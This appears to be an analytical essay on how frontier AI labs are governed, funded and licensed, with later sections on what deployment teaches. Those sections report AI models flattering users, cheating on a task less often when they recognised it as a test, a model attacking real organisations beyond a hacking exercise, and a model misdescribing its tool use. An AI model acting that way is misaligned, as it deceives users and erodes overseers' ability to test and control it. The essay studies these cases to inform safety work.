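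A dispute over military work gives a better idea of who decides. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years, resigned in June over the deal, and a group of London staff began a union drive. Google kept the contract, declined to recognize the union voluntarily, and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service instead.

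Researchers who want to leave DeepMind can find work at several rival companies. According to figures from the data company Zeki, published in Fortune (2026), DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the past year, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. One of the engineers who spoke to Nolan said Google has responded by offering some staff retention bonuses. The possibility of resigning has thus won some researchers better pay, but it has not given DeepMind as an institution a say over how Google uses its models.

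### OpenAI writes independence into its structure

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its directors chose their own successors, so no investor could replace them. They soon found that donations would not pay for their plans.

In 2019 the nonprofit OpenAI moved its staff and operating business into a for-profit company so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. The nonprofit's directors controlled this company, and profits above a set multiple of each investment would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors in writing to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Fried and Reiter report that Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion and held 49 percent of the for-profit company.

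On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit board had more independence than DeepMind's founders had asked for. It had no fiduciary duty to investors and could dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of this only moments before the public did.

Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and much of its cash, and it held a licence to OpenAI's technology. It said publicly that it remained committed to the partnership but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did other investors. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, and one of them replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

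On November 19 the board named a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to lead a new research team. The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Many of them expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they would have lost most of that money if the company collapsed.

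If the board had refused, it would have kept its legal powers and the model weights, but very few people who knew how to use them. Microsoft and the employees could have continued their work elsewhere. The board gave way on November 22. Altman returned, all but one of the other directors agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

The record does not clearly show that these five days were a simple contest between safety and money, which money won. Concern about safety was apparently part of the board's motive, but *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the events remain contested and that an independent review found a breakdown in trust. The board never gave employees a detailed reason for the dismissal. If it had been able to give a clear account of a dangerous product, it might have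 kept more of them on its side, which would have given Microsoft's offer less leverage.

In December 2024 OpenAI's leaders announced a plan to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold a large but non-controlling stake. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap on profits. But the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit, had to approve any such change, and in May 2025 OpenAI abandoned the plan to end the nonprofit's control.

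The structure they accepted in October 2025 removed the profit cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26 percent of the corporation, Microsoft owned 27 percent, and other investors and current and former employees owned the remaining 47 percent. Despite its minority stake, the foundation appoints every director. The directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model satisfies OpenAI's own risk thresholds, and the committee's chair may not be a director of the corporation.

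Musk, who had left the board in 2018, sued OpenAI's leaders in 2024, alleging that they had broken a founding agreement. The May 2026 verdict did not undo the restructuring.

### Laboratories that start with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter calling for his return. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to work on a single product, safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and said their business model kept safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Of the four laboratories, Safe Superintelligence began furthest from commercial deployment.

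The company raised $1 billion in 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025, when Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia joined its investors. Google also agreed to supply it with specialised chips. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, but Sutskever refused to sell, although Gross left to work at Meta. Unlike DeepMind's founders, Sutskever did not need a parent company's permission.

In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that $3 billion goes further than it seems, because larger rivals use so much of their computing power to serve customers and devote so much of their staff's time to product features. He also said that the plan to go straight to superintelligence might change, because the work could take longer than expected and he had come to see value in letting the public encounter powerful AI before it is finished. The second reason is partly about safety, since people find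 it hard to prepare for a technology they have never used. But if the plan can change, a promise to stay out of the market lasts only as long as the founders think it wise, and investors who bought shares at a reported valuation of $32 billion will presumably want a return eventually.

Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all long-serving researchers at Google or Google DeepMind. It is a public benefit corporation that aims to build AI for machine learning, science and engineering. By December it had 43 staff and had raised $1.2 billion from venture capital firms, Google's parent company Alphabet and more than 200 individuals, according to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026). Google also supplies its cloud computing.

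Dean told the *New York Times* that Discovery Loop might make some decisions that do not serve its "purist financial interests" (quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*). Those decisions need not be cautious. Discovery Loop's stated aim is to bring the benefits of science to the world "much faster", and HedgeCo Insights' *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports that it has already run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents try to improve its own models and systems. The same article describes its commercial plans as undefined. A laboratory without product deadlines can still automate AI research, which is one of the main dangers of internal deployment.

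At Anthropic's 2026 rate of spending, the laboratory's $1.2 billion would last less than ten days, or less than three weeks if half of that spending went on serving customers and is excluded. Dean says his team already runs experiments on a scale comparable to that of much larger organizations. If the laboratory tries to train frontier models, it will probably need much more capital, and Alphabet would be an obvious source.

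Alphabet would not let DeepMind become independent, yet it now helps to fund two independent laboratories. It may have been more willing to do this because it did not have to give up anything it already owned. As an investor, it gains if the laboratories succeed, and as a chip supplier, it earns money from their spending on computing.

The table shows what each side controlled. For the two newest companies, the entries on staff equity and intellectual property are based on their status as independent corporations, but their contracts may include exceptions.

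| | DeepMind, 2015–2019 | OpenAI, November 2023 | Safe Superintelligence | Discovery Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Google | Microsoft | Google among its suppliers | Google |
| Cash | Alphabet | Microsoft and other investors | Venture firms, Alphabet, Nvidia | Venture firms, Alphabet, individuals |
| Staff equity | Alphabet shares | Stakes in OpenAI's for-profit arm | Its own shares | Its own shares |
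| Intellectual property | Alphabet | OpenAI, with a licence to Microsoft | Its own | Its own |
| The laboratory's options if talks fail | Resign and start again | Stand firm and lose most of the staff | Find other backers, sell products or sell the company | Find other backers or another cloud provider |
| The funder's options if talks fail | Refuse and keep the laboratory | Hire the staff | Back a rival | Stop investing and rely on Google DeepMind |

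Safe Superintelligence and Discovery Loop are in a better position than DeepMind was, because they own what they make and can look for another supplier. But few companies can provide frontier-scale computing, and most of them also sell AI models, so a laboratory that switches cloud providers may still depend on a competitor.

### Does the legal structure matter?

Lévesque compares three developers with different legal forms. Google is an ordinary for-profit corporation, OpenAI went from nonprofit to capped-profit company to public benefit corporation, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. All three claim to work for the benefit of humanity, but Lévesque judges that they all put financial interest first when the two conflict, because training and running AI systems costs so much that they must keep raising money. She concludes that structure alone does not make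 companies keep their promises, and that the special legal arrangements cannot withstand financial pressure. She expects stock-market listings to weaken them further, although securities law and shareholder activism would give critics some new tools.

Fried and Reiter study what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who can override investors and whom investors cannot vote out. They argue that such guardians can harm both the investors and the mission by doing too much, although the usual complaint is that they do too little. Their two examples are Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman partly for the sake of safety. The attempt ended with Altman staying and Sutskever and other researchers known for caution later leaving to start competitors.

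Two cases are few to generalize from, and the harm to OpenAI's mission is hard to establish. Fried and Reiter write only that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe, and they accept that the directors may have had other motives. Their comparison with "normal directors" is also questionable, since ordinary boards dismiss chief executives too. OpenAI was unusual in how easily its staff could leave together, with a rich partner ready to employ them.

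The two studies are more compatible than they seem. A board that controls votes but not chips, cash or staff will usually give way, as Lévesque expects. If it acts anyway, it may lose in the way Fried and Reiter describe. In both cases, the problem is that the board has legal power but lacks the means to keep the laboratory running.

Neither study shows that structure makes no difference. Lévesque's three companies all sell products and need enormous amounts of capital, so her comparison cannot show how a laboratory with secure funding and no products would behave. And structure clearly did matter in one case at OpenAI. Because it had begun as a nonprofit, two attorneys general could refuse to let its leaders end the nonprofit's control, at a time when investors wanted fewer restrictions. An ordinary company could have made a similar change without asking them.

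The resulting committee may also be better able to enforce its decisions than the 2023 board was. A board that replaces a chief executive needs employees who will work for the new one, while the committee only needs staff to obey an order to hold back a model. Staff are less likely to quit over a month's delay than over the loss of a leader they support. The committee's independence is limited, though, because all but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board. Fried and Reiter note that the attorneys general can in principle step in if the committee neglects its duties, which gives it outside support that the board did not use in 2023.

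Anthropic chose a weaker form of protection. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the directors, but a super-majority of stockholders can abolish the trust and remove the directors it appointed. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and expect it to discourage the trust from confronting investors. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company went public in November 2026. If those votes count towards the super-majority, outside investors cannot abolish the trust unless the founders agree. This would protect the trust from impatient investors but leave it dependent on the founders, who run the company.

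The Pentagon contracts of 2026 allow a rough comparison of companies with different structures. Google, which has no special mission guardians, signed. OpenAI signed a similar agreement, even though a foundation oversees it. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and told the military to stop using its products. OpenAI and Anthropic both have mission guardians, yet they made opposite choices under the same pressure. Their leaders' views probably explain more of this than their charters do, although a charter can help leaders who already want to refuse.

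Even a well-protected laboratory cannot make its rivals behave the same way. Fried and Reiter point out that if only one or two companies have guardians, the others will quickly take any profitable work those companies turn down. They also doubt that many firms will voluntarily install guardians, at least without a kill switch, after what happened at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's.

Missions have lasted better in companies that had no outside investors to pay, or whose mission was good for business. Fried and Reiter name the engineering group Bosch, the browser maker Mozilla and the clothing company Patagonia as firms that have no outside investors and are controlled by mission-driven bodies. The foundation behind the drugmaker Novo Nordisk shares ownership with investors, but its aims rarely conflict with theirs. All four companies earn their own income. A frontier laboratory that wanted the same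 freedom would have to sell or license its models, unless a government or donor was willing to spend billions on it every year.

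## Does a laboratory that licenses its models keep control over how they are used?

OpenAI is the closest thing to a real test, because it set out to be a licensing laboratory. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) said that building a product was the obvious way to get the large amount of money it needed for computing power, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it.

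The plan lasted only a few years. OpenAI began selling software developers access to its models in 2020, and it quickly became a consumer business after releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2023, salespeople from OpenAI and Microsoft were talking to the same customers, according to The Decoder. The years before ChatGPT are the best evidence on a laboratory that licenses its work and mostly stays out of the market, because afterward OpenAI both supplied Microsoft and competed with it.

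Microsoft, OpenAI's licensee, apparently gained power over one of OpenAI's safety promises in their 2019 partnership deal. OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing with another developer, and to help it instead, if that developer came close to building AGI safely first. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and later a founder of Anthropic, made this promise his main safety demand during the negotiations. According to Tech Brew's account of his notes, he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger between OpenAI and such a developer.

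### The Deployment Safety Board

The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to check releases. In a paper for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft dated the board's procedures to 2021, before any law required them. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably included its use in Microsoft's products. Staff documented the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft then did its own review of the finished product, where it could add filters and measure their effect.

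Microsoft did not name the board's members in the paper or explain how they voted or what happened when they disagreed. These details determine how much control OpenAI had. For example, if each company held half the votes, OpenAI could block a release only if a tie counted as a refusal.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, thought the board had little effect. In a June 2024 *New York Times* report, republished by the NZ Herald, he said that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. But the board does not seem to have approved everything. According to a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, the model OpenAI was then preparing for release. Helen Toner, one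 of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. This suggests that even when the board withheld approval, the directors, who had the power to overrule OpenAI's management, might not hear about it.

### Which model ran in India?

In the summer of 2022, OpenAI showed Microsoft the model that became GPT-4, more than six months before announcing it. That autumn, some people in India were using a chatbot named Sydney in Bing. On November 23, one of them complained on a Microsoft support forum that Sydney had written "You are irrelevant and doomed" and added that nobody would believe a complaint. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled what American users saw three months later (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*).

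Kokotajlo made the more serious allegation in 2024, when he said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval before testing a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. His account was second-hand. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it.

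Later reporting supported him. Hagey wrote that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval and that Altman had not told OpenAI's directors. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation in the *New Yorker* drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance.

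Microsoft's statements are hard to reconcile. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. In June 2024 its spokesman Frank Shaw said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft later confirmed the use of GPT-4.

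If GPT-4 did run in India, Shaw's denial was false, but the 2023 statement could still be true, since Microsoft may have started with older models and added GPT-4 in 2022. Shaw's mention of a predecessor also does not fit well with Microsoft's paper from the year before, which dated the joint board's procedures to 2021 and included GPT-4 among the models reviewed. The companies may have agreed on the procedures before they formally created the board.

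Microsoft tested Sydney on the Indian public before launching it elsewhere. GPT-4 was likely part of that test by late 2022, and it is fairly likely that the board had not approved it, although the board's records are not public. It is not known whether GPT-4 or an older model wrote the insults of November 23.

### Bing Chat goes ahead

Microsoft launched the new Bing, with its chatbot, in February 2023. OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training, but Microsoft went ahead, according to a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. Within days the chatbot was arguing with users. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he was not happily married.

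By its own account, Microsoft worked with OpenAI to test whether they could make the model misbehave, ran several more rounds of such tests on the application, and opened the chatbot to a limited group first. It also quickly capped the length of conversations because long ones seemed to confuse the model.

Microsoft executives argued that some problems appear only in public use. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, as saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said Roose's conversation had exposed things that "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

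This argument has some merit, but public testing is useful only if someone reads the complaints. Microsoft had already tested the chatbot on the public, and at least one user had described the problem in detail. The customer service representative who answered on the forum did not seem to know what the product was. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, said in February that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later conceded that his team had missed some cases.

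OpenAI may have had a veto over the launch and chosen not to use it. If Shaw was right that a joint body approved the release, OpenAI's representatives either agreed to it or lost the vote. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI that year, and a laboratory waiting for that much money has good reason to warn against a launch without trying to block it.

Microsoft also had a reason to discount the warning. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had given Microsoft only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT, although Microsoft was already testing its own chatbot. A request to delay from a company with a competing product can look like an attempt to protect its lead. A laboratory with no products might have been more convincing, which is an argument for separating research from deployment more fully than OpenAI and Microsoft did.

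The damage was mostly embarrassment, so the episode may be a poor guide to what either company would do with a model that could help someone build a weapon.

OpenAI, like its licensee, had a reason to hurry. In May 2026, the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI heard testimony from Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by a safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

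Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the court that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. His opinion rested on facts that Musk's lawyer still had to prove. But Murati testified under oath about her own conversation with Altman, which makes her account stronger evidence than Kokotajlo's report of what colleagues told him. By the time of GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI had its own product launches to protect, and the value of a laboratory veto would have depended on how people there used it.

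### The clause that was supposed to end the licence

The deal that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in 2019 covered only "pre-AGI" technology, and Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The clause was meant to keep investors from owning the most powerful systems, so that a nonprofit board could decide how to use them.

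The programmer Simon Willison collected the later versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The table draws on his collection and on the companies' announcement of their new terms (OpenAI, 2025).

| Version | When Microsoft's rights would end | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | When OpenAI achieved AGI | OpenAI's nonprofit board |
| 2023, as reported | When OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | Not public |
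| October 2025 | Models and products: 2032, even after AGI. Research methods: 2030, or verified AGI if sooner | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it |
| April 2026 | Models and products: 2032 | Nobody, because the date is fixed |

The companies could measure the $100 billion definition of AGI, which The Information reported in December 2024, but it was the wrong measure because it tracked profit rather than danger. A model that could design a dangerous virus would not have counted as AGI if it earned very little. Because the threshold was the investors' maximum profit, Microsoft would have kept its licence until OpenAI could pay those investors everything they were due.

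The October 2025 agreement reversed part of the original idea by extending Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement did not define those guardrails or name anyone to judge whether they were appropriate. Microsoft could also pursue AGI itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, it had to stay within limits on computing power that were far above what developers were then using to train leading models.

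The companies set separate terms for "research", which meant the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop its models, along with models it intended only for research or internal deployment. Microsoft kept rights to both until 2030 or verified AGI. This matters for safety because if OpenAI had decided that a model was too dangerous to sell and used it only internally, Microsoft could still have had rights to it. The announcement did not make clear whether Microsoft could have put such a model into a product. For other models, Microsoft's rights covered the weights and the code for running and adapting them, and did not depend on the research deadline.

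In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said their agreement on AGI had not changed, but they changed it two months later. Under the new terms, Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive, Microsoft no longer paid OpenAI a share of revenue, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge reached the same conclusion.

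The clause failed partly because nobody could say exactly what would trigger it, while a great deal of money depended on the answer. The theory of incomplete contracts predicts this kind of gap. OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft by denying it for as long as possible. An expert panel could have made the decision more neutral, but it would still have had to apply a definition that the companies had found difficult.

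The clause was also too drastic for everyday use. It would have ended Microsoft's rights to new technology all at once, but it did not help OpenAI when a chatbot insulted people in 2022. OpenAI could also hardly threaten to invoke it while depending on Microsoft for chips and cash. By 2026 both companies seem to have preferred certainty. Microsoft got a fixed end date, and OpenAI got a limit on its payments and the freedom to license its technology to others.

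Microsoft still sells OpenAI's best models. In September 2026 it launched GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for software developers (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*).

### What a safer licence would contain

A licence written for safety would have to cover smaller events than the arrival of AGI, such as a pilot test, a run of alarming complaints or an unexpected ability. It would need at least five terms, some much easier to enforce than others.

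If the laboratory runs the model and the product company only sends it requests, the laboratory can see how people use the model and can switch it off without going to court. OpenAI never fully had this control, because its licensee, Microsoft, became its exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and so owned the computers. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, though Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply more.

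A laboratory could rent computers from a company that does not sell its models. It could also keep the weights encrypted on the licensee's machines and hold the keys itself, using chips that protect data during processing. The licensee could then turn the model off but could not run it without the laboratory. However, customers might object to a second company seeing their requests.

The contract should give the laboratory a veto over release and define release as any use by people outside the two companies, so that a small pilot in one country needs the same approval as a worldwide launch. Each approval should cover only one version and one use, because a product company that can retrain a model can also weaken its safeguards. A request that the laboratory's representatives do not answer should count as refused.

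The simplest way for a laboratory to enforce a veto is to withhold the weights until it has approved the product. But the product company needs months with a model to build anything around it, as Microsoft did with GPT-4, so the laboratory could give it early access through a limited number of test accounts. A court order is a weaker remedy because the laboratory first has to discover the breach. The joint board reportedly learned of the India test only after users had noticed something wrong.

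A contract that lets the laboratory withdraw a model must also settle who bears the losses. Suppose a product earns $10 million a day, of which the laboratory receives 20 percent, and the laboratory suspends the model for two weeks. The laboratory loses $28 million in revenue. If it must also compensate the product company for the other $112 million, it bears the same cost as an integrated firm would, and most of the benefit of separation disappears. Each side should therefore bear its own losses during a suspension.

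A laboratory could abuse the right to suspend a license to hurt a competitor, as critics accused Anthropic of doing when it cut off Windsurf. To guard against this, the contract could make any suspension apply to the laboratory's own products as well, or require the laboratory to justify the suspension to an arbitrator within, say, ten days. If the licensee has its own copy of the weights, the contract must also require it to stop running them, and someone has to check that it has stopped.

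The product company should have to report serious incidents to the laboratory within a few days and pass on less serious complaints in regular batches, with personal details removed. Even if the laboratory hosted the model itself, it would see users' conversations but not the complaints they later sent to the company. The laboratory could test the reporting system by submitting its own complaints to the company and counting how many were passed on. A fine for each missed report would give the company a reason to look for complaints, including on its own forum.

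An outside auditor should be able to check which version of a model is running, where, and with which filters. Server records showing this might have quickly settled the years-long dispute between the companies and their critics over the Indian case. The laboratory and the product company could jointly fund the auditor, and the laboratory could have the right to suspend the licence if the product company refused access. The auditor should report directly to the laboratory's directors, since OpenAI's directors reportedly did not hear about the Indian case from their chief executive.

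Even these terms would fail if both companies agreed to waive them for a quicker launch, so a third party would need the right to object. For OpenAI, that could be the attorneys general who already supervise its foundation. For other laboratories, a regulator could make the terms a condition of selling the model.

OpenAI is now better placed to ask for such terms, because a non-exclusive licence lets it look for other sellers if Microsoft refuses. But OpenAI would have to keep track of each new licensee's tests, complaints and copies of the model.

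## What would researchers, regulators and the public stop learning?

A laboratory that lets another company sell its models learns only as much about how people use them as its licence entitles it to know. If nobody sells a model, the laboratory has no customers to learn from. Outside researchers and journalists also learn less, because they can study only the models they can use.

### What use teaches developers

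OpenAI and some other developers argue for releasing a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. As Microsoft's executives argued after Bing Chat, users find faults that tests miss. If users find them while models are still fairly weak, the damage is small and the developer can correct the faults before releasing the next model. The public also gets time to adapt, which is partly why Sutskever came to doubt his plan to go straight to superintelligence.

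Foresight is limited. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and says that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. But the argument for gradual release works only for faults that people notice and developers can reverse. It is a poor guide to releasing a model that could help someone make a virus, because the first sign of a fault might be a catastrophe.

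A well-documented test of the argument came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it got through the company's checks. Automated tests of ability and behavior generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Some staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but nobody named flattery as the problem. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch process had no test for this kind of flattery, usually called sycophancy.

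OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' unease and released the update on April 24 and 25. Staff watched early use over the next two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

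Within days, real use exposed a fault that every earlier check had let through. OpenAI also learned how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before.

However, customers' approval had also helped cause the fault. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and the company believes that the added reward, along with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. It first explained, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI then released the update partly because trial users liked it. A company that measures success by customer approval can easily miss faults that please customers.

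A laboratory without customers would not have had those ratings to train on, and it might have listened more closely to its testers. It could still have produced a flattering model, because the people it paid to compare answers might also have preferred agreeable ones. It would then have depended on the seller to notice the flattery. Both companies would have had to act to fix the model, since the seller would probably control the system prompt and the laboratory would have to supply or approve the older version. OpenAI changed the prompt and restored the older version itself within about two days of seeing the problem.

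An independent laboratory without customers could make most of the improvements OpenAI promised afterward. OpenAI said it would give testers' judgement more weight, treat bad behavior as a reason to block a launch, and add tests for sycophancy. But it decided to add the sycophancy tests only after the public had shown they were needed.

Monitoring also detects deliberate misuse of models. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) cites a report in which Anthropic described customers using Claude to commit recruitment fraud, write malware, collect stolen passwords and run fake social media accounts for political campaigns. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more serious case. Two months earlier, it had noticed hackers using Claude Code to attack about thirty organizations. It believed the hackers were working for the Chinese state. They had divided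 the attack into small tasks and told the model they were testing a client's defences.

A test before release would have had trouble finding this misuse, because each request looked like ordinary security work and only the pattern across requests revealed the hackers. If a laboratory had licensed the model and handed over the weights, it would need the seller to look for such patterns. Both kinds of report come from a company that chooses what to publish, so they show that monitoring catches some misuse but not how much it misses.

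### Tests that models recognize

A laboratory with no customers would have to rely more on tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before release, warned in December 2026 that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026).

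Anthropic tried to measure how often suspecting a test changes what a model does by examining its models' internal states during safety audits. It found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

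Other evidence is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, given a task it could complete by cheating, cheated in 34 percent of attempts. The rate fell to 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task measured the model's behavior, while the previous version's rate barely changed. The experiment was quick and used a single task, and the researcher calls it "very tentative". If the result holds up, Fable 5.2 can look much more honest than it is in tests that it recognizes.

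Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, accurately or not, changed the results a great deal.

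A model can be dangerous because it treats everything in a test as simulated. In 2026 AISI gave another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had a live internet connection, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)).

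In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on unsound grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so its mistake about the test explains only part of its behaviour.

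A laboratory that relied on tests alone would not know whether the results made its models look better or worse than they are. To find out, it would have to compare the results with real use, but it could observe only its own staff using the models.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has found a partial substitute for release. Its staff take real conversations with an older model, delete the last answer and have the new model write another. They count how often the new answers are bad. Models rarely classify these conversations as tests. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones and nearly all of the examples in conventional tests.

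Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed about 1.3 million conversations to predict how often 20 kinds of bad behavior would occur after release, then checked the predictions against what happened. In 13 cases, a behavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common and the method could be compared with tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, and the tests did so in 7.

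Exact rates were harder to predict. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. That model used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search about 35 times per 100,000 answers, instead of the predicted 1.7. On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behavior rarer than about one message in 200,000. Developers would still need tests designed specifically for rare and catastrophic behavior.

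A laboratory without users could replay public collections of chats to estimate how its models would behave. Estimates from one collection, WildChat, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent conversations. This fairly modest loss of accuracy weakens the claim that only a company with customers can know how its models behave. But public collections exist only because somebody released a chatbot and people used it, and they become less useful as people's habits change.

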